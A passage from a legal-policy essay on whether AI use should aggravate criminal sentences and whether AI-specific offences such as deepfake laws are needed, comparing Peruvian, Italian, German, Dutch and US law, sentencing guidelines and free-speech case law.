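It is therefore impossible to say how much AI-enabled harm goes unpunished because no offence covers it, and how much because evidence or resources are lacking. Answering that would require a sample of complaints, including those the police declined to record, that noted whether AI was involved and why each case ended. For fraud, the evidence strongly suggests that investigation is the main obstacle. For sexual deepfakes, the balance depends on the country and the date. A complaint that English police could not have pursued as an intimate-image offence in 2023 might now fail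 only because nobody can trace the account.

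## Use of AI as an aggravating circumstance

A legislature that considers existing penalties for AI-enabled crime too lenient can make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance, which raises the sentence for an offence without creating a new one. A man who clones a grandson's voice to obtain 10,000 dollars would still be guilty of fraud, but he would face a longer sentence than someone who told the same lie by imitating the voice himself.

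Treating AI use as an aggravating circumstance helps only where the defendant is already guilty of an offence. It can narrow a labelling gap by making the penalty better reflect the wrong, but it cannot supply a missing element of an offence or help identify an unknown offender. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant used AI. In the British energy company case, a court could convict the caller of fraud whether or not the voice was synthetic, but it could increase his sentence for using AI only if it found that he had used it.

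### Peru and Italy

In April 2025, Peru's Law 32314 added the use of AI to the general list of aggravating circumstances in article 46 of the Penal Code. The law also made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for several individual offences.

Peruvian judges divide the sentencing range for an offence into three equal parts. If there are aggravating circumstances and no mitigating ones, the sentence must fall in the top third. For an offence carrying one to seven years, a defendant with no aggravating or mitigating circumstances would receive one to three years, while a defendant whose only such circumstance was the use of AI would receive five to seven. The general provision does not appear to require proof that AI made the offence worse.

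Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, is more selective. It added a circumstance to article 61 of the criminal code that can apply to any offence committed using AI, but only if one of three conditions is met:

- the AI system was an "insidious means", because of its nature or the way the offender used it;
- its use hindered public or private defence, meaning the ability of the authorities or the victim to protect against the offence; or
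- its use made the consequences of the offence worse.

The circumstance raises the sentence by up to a third, so the three-year maximum for ordinary fraud becomes four years. But a judge can decide that mitigating circumstances cancel out the increase.

For a few offences, the Italian law sets a higher sentencing range instead. Using deception to stop someone exercising a political right normally carries one to five years in prison, but two to six if the offender used AI. Robocalls like those that imitated President Biden could fall under this provision if they kept someone from voting.

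In its reply to the Council of Europe in September 2025, when the law was still a bill, Italy described the kind of fraud it had in mind. Criminals had cloned the defence minister's voice and asked wealthy entrepreneurs for money, supposedly to ransom journalists kidnapped abroad. At least one victim sent about 1 million euros. The cloned voice is a good example of an insidious means, and it also made the lie harder to detect. But the legality principle prevents courts from applying the new circumstance to this fraud, because the criminals acted before the law came into force. The law is also so recent that Italian courts have had little time to interpret it.

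### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany told the Council of Europe that it did not need a provision making the use of AI an aggravating circumstance. Section 46 of its criminal code requires judges to weigh the circumstances for and against the offender, including how he carried out the offence and the consequences for which he is to blame. The section applies to every offence. A judge can therefore treat a voice clone as aggravating in one case and ignore AI in another. Germany knew of no decision that had yet treated the use of AI as aggravating.

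The Dutch government replied that the use of AI to commit an offence is "in itself not relevant", and that no provision automatically treats it as aggravating. Dutch judges can still consider what the AI did. When the Amsterdam court sentenced the man who had made a sexual deepfake of Welmoed Sijtsma, it stressed that such material can rarely be removed completely from the internet and that victims may face it again for years. It also held against him that he had posted the video to see what others thought of it, with little regard for her. These factors would have been equally relevant if he had edited the video by hand.

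The German and Dutch positions differ less than they appear to, because both let the judge consider the effects of AI when deciding the punishment without giving every offender who used it a longer sentence.

### The US bills

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. According to NBC News' *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), the bill would double the maximum fine for defrauding a financial institution to $2 million if the offender knowingly used AI. Wire fraud committed with AI would carry up to 30 years in prison. The usual maximum is 20 years, but it is already 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution.

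The bill would also make it a crime to impersonate federal officials with deepfakes, after people used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It exempts satire and other protected speech that carries a clear disclosure. Under 18 U.S.C. § 912, someone who pretends to be a federal official and acts in that role or obtains something of value already faces up to three years in prison.

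Senators Lisa Blunt Rochester and Tim Sheehy introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would create criminal penalties for using synthetic media to defraud or extort. The bill would also set up a working group on technical standards and give the Federal Trade Commission power to act against AI impersonation schemes. Mobile ID World's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Takes Aim at AI Voice Cloning and Deepfake Fraud* presents the bill as filling a gap, because existing law has no criminal penalties tailored to AI impersonation. The wording of existing law does leave that gap, but the wire fraud offence already covers most of the conduct.

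Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

Higher maximum sentences would probably change little, because judges seldom impose the maximum. Michael Smith, who used bots to collect royalties on AI-generated songs, received 18 months when the law allowed up to five years. The federal sentencing guidelines usually have more influence. Judges must calculate the guidelines' recommended range, although they may impose a sentence outside it.

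### A worked example

Under the guidelines, a fraud starts at a base level, which is 7 for wire fraud, and gains levels for facts such as the amount of the loss. The loss table in force since 1 November 2026, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), adds two levels for a loss of more than $9,000 and 12 for a loss of more than $350,000. A separate table converts the total into a sentencing range in months.

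Suppose one fraudster uses a cloned voice to take $400,000 from a company, and another uses one to take $10,000 from a grandmother. The fraud against the company is at level 19 (7 + 12), and the fraud against the grandmother is at level 9 (7 + 2).

If the court finds that the defendant used "sophisticated means", it adds two levels, and raises the total to 12 if it is still lower. Eichner argues that this is the only increase prosecutors can seek for the deepfake itself, because the guidelines' identity theft provisions do not fit his model scenario. He suggests two alternative amendments for frauds that use another person's means of identification: one would add two levels, with a minimum total of 12, and the other would add four, with a minimum of 20.

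The table gives the ranges for a defendant in the lowest criminal history category, before other adjustments such as a reduction for pleading guilty.

| Calculation | $400,000 fraud | $10,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Base level and loss | Level 19: 30–37 months | Level 9: 4–10 months |
| With sophisticated means | Level 21: 37–46 months | Level 12: 10–16 months |
| With sophisticated means and Eichner's two levels | Level 23: 46–57 months | Level 14: 15–21 months |
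| With sophisticated means and Eichner's four levels | Level 25: 57–71 months | Level 20: 33–41 months |
| With sophisticated means and a conviction for aggravated identity theft | 61–70 months | 34–40 months |

Eichner's four-level increase would add 20 to 25 months to the range for the company fraud once the court had found sophisticated means. The effect on the grandmother's case would be proportionally much greater, because the minimum offence level of 20 would more than double the range. That minimum would also give the same result for a loss of $500 as for one of $10,000.

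The last row adds the two years that existing law makes mandatory for aggravated identity theft, which produces almost the same sentences as Eichner's four-level proposal. Courts would not normally apply both, because a note to the guidelines bars them from raising a fraud sentence for using a means of identification if they are also sentencing the defendant for aggravated identity theft. Unless the Sentencing Commission changed that note, his proposal would matter mainly where prosecutors had not charged identity theft or had dropped the charge in a plea deal.

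Eichner also relies on a 2022 Sentencing Commission study that found a statistically significant fall in reoffending among people who served at least 60 months. His two-level proposal would leave both fraudsters below that threshold. The finding concerns federal offenders in general, so it supports longer sentences for other crimes as much as for deepfake fraud.

### Whether a deepfake is sophisticated

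The guidelines define sophisticated means as "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct in carrying out or hiding the offence. A fraudster who stages a video conference with several false colleagues may meet that test, but uploading a short recording to a website and typing a script is simple, even if the result is convincing. The increase may become harder to justify as the tools become simpler to use.

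The Sentencing Commission considered a new definition in a proposal published in the Federal Register (2025). It would have covered offences that were unusually complex for their kind, including those that were complex because of "advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission had heard complaints that courts were applying the existing increase to commonplace technology, so it proposed wording that would limit the increase to uses of technology beyond those of an ordinary user.

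Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a comment from a group that promotes free enterprise and limited government, objected that the phrase seemed aimed at AI. If so, it argued, the guidelines should mention AI and explain why AI makes a difference. It warned that otherwise a fraudster might receive a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car.

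The Commission did not adopt the definition in 2026. Steptoe's *The inflation adjustment 2026 sentencing amendments explained* (2026) describes the final package as incremental, with several proposals left for later. The package's main change for fraud was to adjust the loss table for inflation, which lowered some sentences. A deepfake fraud of $300,000 now starts at 24 to 30 months, compared with 30 to 37 under the old table.

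### Whether AI makes the crime more harmful

An automatic sentence increase for using AI is justified only if AI makes the crime more harmful or the offender more culpable, and courts would otherwise fail to take this into account.

Supporters of the first claim usually point to scale. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor and lawyer quoted by NBC News, says AI gives fraud a very different scale, scope and speed than in the past. AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, said AI had generated about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. That increase shows how quickly fraudsters adopted the tools, but not that an AI-generated receipt costs an employer more than one made with ordinary editing software.

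If AI increases the scale of a fraud, the US sentencing guidelines already account for the greater harm. They add offence levels as the loss rises, including money the fraudster intended to take but did not get. They also add two levels if there were ten or more victims, and up to six if many suffered substantial financial hardship. A further increase for using AI, if justified only by scale, would punish the same harm twice.

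The loss table does not count non-financial harm, such as the grandmother's terror when she believes her grandson is in danger. The Commission's 2025 proposals would have addressed this without mentioning AI, by adding two to four levels for substantial non-economic harm, including psychological and reputational harm. Washington Legal Foundation opposed the increase as too broad, warning that prosecutors could use sentencing to punish conduct they had not charged. The final package did not include the increase.

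### Whether AI makes the offender more culpable

Courts often treat careful planning as aggravating because it shows determination. AI can make planning unnecessary. NBC News notes that people who once would not have made the effort to commit fraud can now produce a false document by typing a few phrases. If determination is what justifies the harsher sentence, someone who does this shows less of it than a forger who spends a week on the same document, and deserves no extra punishment for using AI.

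A better argument is that the offender's choice of method makes the offence worse. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to deceive his grandmother deliberately exploits her trust and defeats her ability to recognise a relative's voice, a precaution most people rely on. Italy's reference to insidious means reflects this idea. The argument justifies a longer sentence for this kind of deception, but it applies equally to a skilled mimic who uses no AI.

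Supporters can also argue that if AI makes a crime cheaper and easier to commit, a heavier penalty might restore deterrence, whether or not each offender is more blameworthy. But a penalty deters only people who think they may be caught, and charge rates for online fraud are very low. Minor participants, such as people who lend out their bank accounts, might also receive longer sentences unless the law required each defendant to have known that AI was used.

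### Whether existing sentencing factors miss it

Where judges have broad sentencing discretion, as in Germany and the Netherlands, they already seem able to consider everything relevant about an offender's use of AI. A rule expressly making AI use an aggravating circumstance could make sentences more consistent, but only by requiring courts to treat different uses of AI alike.

The case for listing AI use as an aggravating circumstance is stronger where sentencing depends on fixed increases, since a fact missing from the list may count for little. But US experience with such increases is discouraging. The federal sentencing guidelines add two levels for using a computer in many child pornography cases, a rule written when computer use was less common. By 2019, more than 95% of offenders sentenced for possessing, receiving or distributing such material received the increase, so it raised sentences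 generally instead of distinguishing the worst offenders. An increase for using AI could become just as routine within a few years.

### Spell-checking a fraudulent email

Suppose two men send the same false investment offer to the same number of people, but one first asks a chatbot to correct his spelling. On a literal reading, he has used AI to commit fraud. In Peru, that could move his sentence from the bottom third of the range to the top third. The House bill might also cover him, since he knowingly used AI as part of the crime. A German judge could give the spell-check no weight.

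Italy's conditions offer some protection, but less than they seem to. The FBI has warned that AI can correct errors that would otherwise alert victims to a fraud. A prosecutor could therefore argue that using AI to check spelling hindered the victims' ability to protect themselves. An Italian court could reject that argument by requiring a substantial effect on the victims' defences.

A legislature that wants a fixed increase would do better to describe the method that makes the deception worse, such as a convincing imitation of someone the victim knows and trusts. That would cover the grandson's cloned voice and the fake chief financial officer in the Arup case, but not the spell-checked email. It would also cover a human mimic, who exploits the same trust. Eichner's proposals partly do this, because they refer to another person's means of identification and do not mention AI. But they would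 also apply to a thief who types in a stolen card number, which makes a minimum level of 20 hard to defend.

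## The argument for AI-specific offences, premise by premise

The argument for AI-specific offences has five premises, though its supporters rarely set out all of them:

1. Some AI-enabled conduct deserves punishment.
2. Existing offences do not reach that conduct.
3. Courts cannot, or should not, stretch existing offences to reach it.
4. The new law must mention AI, because rewording a general offence would not be enough.
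5. The new offence would do more good than harm.

All five premises must be true of the same conduct. Suppose a scammer uses a cloned voice to take 10,000 dollars from a grandmother, in a country whose intimate-image offence covers only genuine photographs. Fraud already covers the scam, and a better definition of an intimate image would not help her. A campaigner therefore can't combine her loss with the gap in the intimate-image offence to show that the country needs a deepfake law.

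### Whether the conduct deserves punishment

Few people deny that some AI-enabled conduct deserves punishment. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German institute that studies digital society, supports a new German law because online abuse causes psychological harm and distorts public debate. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2025), the bill from the German states, adds that convincing fakes are easier to make than ever.

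Some fakes do more harm to the public than to any one person. Peralta Gutiérrez mentions a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved US share prices. Someone who posted it to profit from falling prices would deserve punishment, and market manipulation laws would probably apply. It is less clear that someone who posted it as a joke deserves prison. Someone who shared it believing it was real has only made a mistake.

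The main objection is that falsity alone does not justify punishment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal offence of lying about military medals, in the case of a man who had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The leading opinion distinguished such lies from fraud and perjury, which threaten a specific injury. Similarly, a delegation to the Council of Europe thought an offence covering deepfakes that damage someone's reputation would be too broad to include in an international criminal instrument without endangering free expression.

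The premise is therefore true of sexual deepfakes, fraud and fabrications made to cause serious harm, but not of deepfakes in general, which include satire and film effects.

### Whether existing offences already cover it

The Council of Europe has surveyed its member states twice. In July 2025 it sent them a questionnaire on AI and criminal liability, and 28 replied, according to the *List of Decisions* (2026) from a March meeting of its crime committee's bureau. This was the survey in which half of the states knew of cases or investigations involving AI and 77% of the reported offences were sexual.

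These figures, like recorded crime statistics, cannot show what the law leaves out, because a state with a serious gap in its legal definitions might have no investigations to report.

The committee was due to draft an instrument on criminal liability for AI by the end of 2025, according to a Council of Europe background paper. That December its working group decided the subject was too broad and chose to focus on deepfakes. In January 2026 it sent a second questionnaire to its 19 national delegations, and 16 replied.

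Twelve states supported an international instrument on deepfakes and criminal law, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one, and two did not answer. Eleven favoured a recommendation, which would not bind governments. Only four favoured a protocol to an existing convention, and only three favoured a new convention. At least one state accepted all three.

Support varied by subject. Only two states opposed covering sexual deepfakes. Ten wanted the instrument to cover fraud and impersonation, eight wanted it to cover serious harm to reputation, and eight wanted it to cover deceiving the public about elections, public order or security.

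These answers do not show that national offences have gaps either, because the questions were about what an international instrument should contain, and a state can want a common standard for conduct it already punishes. One state thought existing international instruments dealt with deepfakes to a large extent, eight to some extent, five to a limited extent and two not at all.

Several governments raised this problem. The Netherlands wanted to know what existing instruments cover and where gaps remain. Norway, which had not yet identified an urgent need for a new instrument, asked for a more thorough analysis of the same question. The United Kingdom saw no need for one and pointed to existing agreements, including the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and AI.

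The work has continued despite these doubts. The United Kingdom questioned whether the committee's mandate was still valid, but the bureau decided in March 2026 that it did not need reconsidering. The Council of Europe's June *List of Decisions* (2026) reports that the working group had confirmed by a majority its choice of a recommendation and had examined a first draft on 22 May. It widened the draft's scope from sexually explicit images to intimate images and planned to review a revised version section by section in October.

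In its reply to the 2025 survey, which the Council of Europe published that September, the German government said it planned no reform of criminal liability for AI because general rules applied and "no gaps have been identified so far". But in answer to a question about deepfakes, it said the coalition agreement included a promise to close "criminal liability loopholes" in their distribution. The Bundesrat's bill had reached the federal parliament about three weeks before the replies were published.

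The two answers are compatible if the government meant that AI creates no general problem for criminal law but that the law on deepfakes has a specific gap. Taken literally, though, the claim that nobody had found a gap was soon out of date. On 7 October 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to close existing gaps in criminal liability, according to the Bundesregierung's *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (2026).

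German lawyers disagree about how large the gap is. The Universität Würzburg's *Strafrechtliche Erfassung von Deepfakes*, an opinion by Johannes Härtlein from March 2026, cites two legal writers, Vassilaki and Beukelmann, who think that existing offences such as insult, defamation and the misuse of images are sufficient. Härtlein disagrees, though he accepts that insult and defamation often cover deepfakes that damage a reputation. He points out that the pornography offences protect people from unwanted exposure to explicit material but not from appearing in it against their will.

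Another possibility is that the law is adequate but the authorities do not enforce it. Members of the German parliament raised this in a question that the federal government answered in May (Bundesregierung, 2026). In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the Deutscher Juristinnenbund, an association of women lawyers, welcomed the justice ministry's draft bill for addressing both legal gaps and enforcement problems.

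Whether existing offences apply therefore depends on the country, the date and the type of conduct. Canada's intimate-image offence did not cover fake nudes of adults until July 2026, but existing offences cover most AI-enabled fraud almost everywhere.

### Whether courts could extend the existing offences

A court might interpret an offence to cover conduct that it does not clearly cover. The main reason to leave the problem to the legislature instead is the legality principle. Härtlein applies this principle to the dispute over the word *Bildaufnahme* in section 201a of the German criminal code. He argues that, for historical and structural reasons, the word can only mean a direct capture of the outside world, so a judge who applied it to a synthetic image would be going beyond the law.

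English judges have accepted a similar limit. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), prosecutors charged a man with public nuisance for sending hundreds of racist letters and packages to individuals. The House of Lords held that the offence required an injury to the community or a section of it, which separate letters to individuals did not cause. Lord Bingham said that judges had no power to create new offences, or to widen existing ones to punish conduct of a type not previously punishable.

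The opposing view is that courts have always developed criminal law and can do so faster than legislatures. In *Lenity and Federal Common Law Crimes* (1994), Dan Kahan argued that Congress often writes broad offences and in effect leaves courts to fill in the detail. On his view, the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favour, hinders courts in doing this and helps people who look for loopholes. Courts have, for example, applied the general wording of the US mail and wire fraud statutes to schemes that Congress did not foresee.

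Kahan's argument is fairly persuasive for fraud, because someone who lies to obtain money can hardly complain that the method was new. It is weaker for fabricated speech and images, because political satirists also work close to the limits of the law and need to know what is legal before they publish.

The Amsterdam judgment on the sexual deepfake of a television presenter shows that a court can sometimes apply an existing offence to new conduct without straining its wording, because the ordinary meaning of the word for an image already included the deepfake. Where the wording does not cover the conduct, the legislature has to act. It may also act where the wording is unclear, so that victims and police do not have to wait years for a ruling. But neither reason requires the new wording to mention AI.

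### Whether the law has to mention AI

The dispute over technology-specific law is older than generative AI. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, argued against treating internet law as a separate subject. He said that collecting cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and veterinary care into a "law of the horse" would teach little, because the rules come from general subjects such as contract and tort. He advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks. He also doubted that lawyers understood a fast-changing technology well enough to design special rules for it.

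One view of AI-enabled crime is that fraud committed with a cloned voice belongs with other frauds, not with sexual deepfakes, because deceiving someone with a cloned voice is more like sending them a forged letter than making a fake nude of them.

Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999) that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place. One of his examples was the law against selling pornography to children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website operator in 1999 could not. The law depended on a feature of the physical world that was missing online, so it protected children less well there.

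Cloned voices fit Lessig's account well. Sounding exactly like someone's grandson used to take unusual talent, and that difficulty protected people without any help from the law. AI has removed the difficulty, so new law may be necessary even though the meaning of the old offences has not changed.

This does not mean that the new law must be an AI-specific offence. Lessig was mainly interested in how governments could influence the design of technology, which for AI would mean rules on watermarks or safeguards in image generators. An offence of imitating a real person's voice to cause serious harm would also address the change, and would apply to human mimics too.

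Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), treats technological neutrality as a useful starting point rather than a rule for every case. General wording lasts longer, but if it is too abstract, people cannot tell what it covers.

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm defends technology-specific wording because it goes out of date, which forces the legislature to reconsider the law when the technology changes. This is attractive for police surveillance powers, because the state loses an outdated power until lawmakers renew it. An outdated criminal offence also protects liberty, but it leaves victims unprotected until the legislature amends it.

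#### Two ways to draft a deepfake offence

Under the first of two drafting approaches in Härtlein's opinion, a legislature creates one offence based on the tool, covering realistic digital fakes whatever harm they do, as the Bundesrat proposed. Under the second, it starts from the interests it wants to protect and amends each existing group of offences where that group falls short. The German justice ministry took the second approach. According to a Bundestag paper, its draft had one offence for sexual deepfakes and another for other deepfakes capable of seriously damaging a person's reputation.

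Organising the law around protected interests makes it clearer what each offence covers, but it can leave gaps between offences. Härtlein mentions election disinformation and identity theft as possible gaps. The digital industry association BVDW (2026) welcomed the ministry's offence on reputation because it does not criminalise a technology as a whole and applies only when deceptive content harms someone's legal interests.

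The ministry's draft also shows how wording aimed at deepfakes can fail to cover some of them. Its sexual offence applied to a *Bildaufnahme* (image recording) that someone had altered or combined with other content. That fits an app that undresses the person in an uploaded photograph. But a model may be able to depict a celebrity from its training alone, without an uploaded picture. Härtlein doubted that the offence would clearly cover the result, even though celebrities are frequent targets. He recommended technology-neutral wording.

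The German debate also exposed a problem with focusing on deepfakes at all. It followed allegations by the actress Collien Fernandes that someone had used fake profiles in her name to send pornographic material to men she knew. *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (Koever, 2026) reports that Fernandes said the ministry's draft would not have covered her case. Lawyers for the man she accuses dispute parts of her account.

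The cabinet's version adds an offence of running a fake account in another person's name if the account could seriously damage that person's reputation. This offence does not depend on AI, since someone can run such an account with only a name and a few genuine photographs.

#### The EL PACCTO Model Law

The fullest set of AI-specific offences is in *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (2025), which Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto drafted for EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme on justice and security in Latin America and the Caribbean. The model law is not binding, and countries can adopt all or part of it. Peralta also drafted the Council of Europe's discussion paper on deepfakes, so the two documents are not independent evidence that such laws are needed.

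| Provision | What it punishes | What it adds to typical existing offences |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Using AI to abuse someone's trust or commit fraud for gain | Little, because fraud already covers most of this |
| Article 7 | Using AI to target or manipulate victims in order to commit a crime, to hide a crime or evidence, or to attack critical infrastructure | Liability at an earlier stage, before there is an attempt |
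| Articles 8 and 11 | Making or supplying technology in order to commit the listed offences | Liability for suppliers without proof of a customer's crime |
| Article 9 | AI-generated sexual material showing real or fictitious children | Coverage of invented children where the law requires a real child |
| Article 10 | Deepfakes that harm a person, influence an election, provoke a war or manipulate a market | Coverage of fakes that general offences may miss |

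The model law also makes AI use an aggravating circumstance in a wide range of crimes.

Article 7 is the clearest example of a rule that depends on the tool. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to pick out lonely widowers on a dating site so that he can defraud them. He commits an offence before he contacts anyone, because the article applies "regardless of the result". A man who makes the same list for the same purpose by reading the profiles himself commits no offence. If making such a list is dangerous enough to punish, it is hard to see why only the first man should be punished.

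Each of the main offences in Article 10 covers a person who uses a deepfake, "including anyone who" makes available an intimate image without the subject's consent. That clause makes sense in an offence about sexual images, but it also appears in the offences on elections, war and market manipulation. A defendant who faked a president's declaration of war could argue that the article covers only intimate images. A court would probably reject that argument, but a country that copied the text would leave defendants free to make it.

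The basic offence in Article 10 also requires intent to cause harm or make a profit. A man who posts a sexual deepfake of a colleague to amuse strangers may intend neither, so the model law has the same weakness that England removed from its own offence in 2024.

The model law also provides that the complexity or autonomy of an AI system cannot exempt anyone from liability. But its offences generally require intent or a criminal purpose, and that provision does not supply the mental element when an AI agent causes harm that nobody wanted. The model law has no offence that imposes duties on people who develop or run such agents. Such an offence would have to specify which systems it covers, which is the strongest argument for a law that mentions AI.

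Peralta and colleagues argue for common offences partly because two countries can cooperate more easily when both treat the conduct as a crime. This is a good reason for countries to punish the same conduct, but they could do so with technology-neutral wording. The model law's powers to preserve data and seize AI systems may be more useful, since they address the proof gap.

The Council of Europe's plans are more cautious. Peralta Gutiérrez's outline for the recommendation includes "technological neutrality where appropriate" among its principles. The recommendation would encourage states to check that their laws adequately cover fraud and impersonation, through either technology-neutral provisions or specific clarification.

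### Whether a new offence does more good than harm

A new offence can have benefits even if it covers little new conduct. James Chalmers and Fiona Leverick argue in *Fair Labelling in Criminal Law* (2008) that the name of an offence matters to the offender, the victim and the agencies that later rely on the criminal record. An offence that describes the wrong may also help police recognise it when a victim complains. Supporters can weigh these benefits against the main risks, which are that the offence could harm free speech, harm privacy, or become less useful as technology changes.

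#### Election deepfakes and free speech

US courts have tested the risk to free speech most directly in challenges to laws on election deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own record. California then passed AB 2839, which let candidates, officials and ordinary recipients sue over materially deceptive election content distributed with malice. The law required parody to carry a label in letters as large as the largest text in the video. Kohls objected that such a label would fill his whole screen.

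In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment, reasoning that the state could protect elections with less restrictive means, such as candidates' replies and existing defamation law. He also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

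AB 2839 created civil claims, but Minnesota made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before a party convention or after absentee voting begins. The offender must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. A federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025, and an appeals court upheld her decision, but neither court decided whether the offence was constitutional. Kohls lacked standing because the offence did not cover his labelled parodies, and Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

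The social media company X brought its own challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025. It argued that the offence is too vague and would lead platforms to delete lawful political speech, because they risk prosecution for wrongly leaving a post online but not for wrongly deleting one. X also relied on Section 230. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii ruled against the state's election deepfake law, which also carried criminal penalties, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

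Supporters of these laws can reply that a convincing fake released the night before an election leaves no time to respond. The argument is serious, but it supports a narrow offence, such as one limited to the last few days before an election or to lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law would not need to mention AI.

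The California law was invalid because it punished political falsehoods without requiring proof of a specific injury, not because it referred to AI. Technology-neutral wording would not solve this problem. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down an older Minnesota offence of making false statements about ballot questions, which applied to any medium.

Laws on intimate images are easier to defend against free-speech challenges. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's offence of sharing such images without consent, because it was narrow and protected privacy. The case concerned genuine images, so a court might reason differently about fakes, but a sexual deepfake of a private person contributes very little to public debate.

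Outside the United States, legislatures have more freedom to restrict speech. In 2024, Latvia made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence elections or the appointment of public officials. European human rights law still requires restrictions on political speech to be necessary and proportionate. Reputation and elections were among the subjects on which the Council of Europe's delegations agreed least.

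#### Searches, mistakes and lawful work

The way police enforce an offence can also cause harm. Härtlein shares the worry about searches for privately made sexual deepfakes, which he thinks could make the whole law seem disproportionate. He expects a ban on private creation to give victims little more than symbolic help. He argues that the EU's ban on nudification tools will reduce the number of people who can make such images anyway. The European Parliament backed that ban in June 2026, according to Kammer (2026), *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*.

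That prediction may be too optimistic, because people can easily run image models on their own computers. The objection about searches is stronger, but it depends on police powers as well as the offence. A legislature could make private creation an offence without allowing police to scan personal files for it.

Unclear wording may also criminalise people who have done nothing wrong. The photographers' association Freelens criticised unclear terms in both of the German draft's deepfake offences. It was more concerned about a related offence on sexualised pictures of clothed people, which it thought could seriously affect professional photography. The cabinet has since narrowed that offence to pictures that aim to present the body in a sexualised way. This suggests that consultation can remove some of the harm before a law takes effect, though legislators may not take the time to consult after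 a scandal.

#### Outdated wording and fakes made by hand

AI-specific wording can become outdated in two ways. The technology may change so that new fakes fall outside the definition, as Härtlein feared would happen with images generated without an uploaded photograph. Or AI may become so common that the definition covers far more than the legislature intended. For example, if every phone camera uses AI to sharpen faces, almost any portrait could count as "AI-manipulated".

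The model law's definition of a deepfake limits the second risk by requiring that the content falsely appear authentic or truthful. But it covers only content that AI has generated or manipulated. Suppose two people each make a convincing fake picture of the same politician taking a bribe, one with an AI image generator and the other with ordinary editing software. The pictures do the same damage, but only the first is a deepfake under that definition.

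Minnesota's definition is wider. It covers fakes that depend substantially on "technical means", but not those that rely on a human impersonator. A comedian who imitated a candidate's voice perfectly and passed the recording off as genuine would commit no offence under it. A legislature might accept this to protect traditional mimicry, but a listener who mistakes the recording for the candidate is equally deceived.

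Defenders of AI-specific offences can answer that the law need not deal with every version of a wrong at once. If AI produces nearly all the convincing fakes, an offence limited to AI will cover nearly all the offenders. This reply is fair where hand-made fakes are rare and the legislature wants to move carefully. It is less convincing where the legislature could just as easily use technology-neutral wording, as in England's offence of sharing intimate images.
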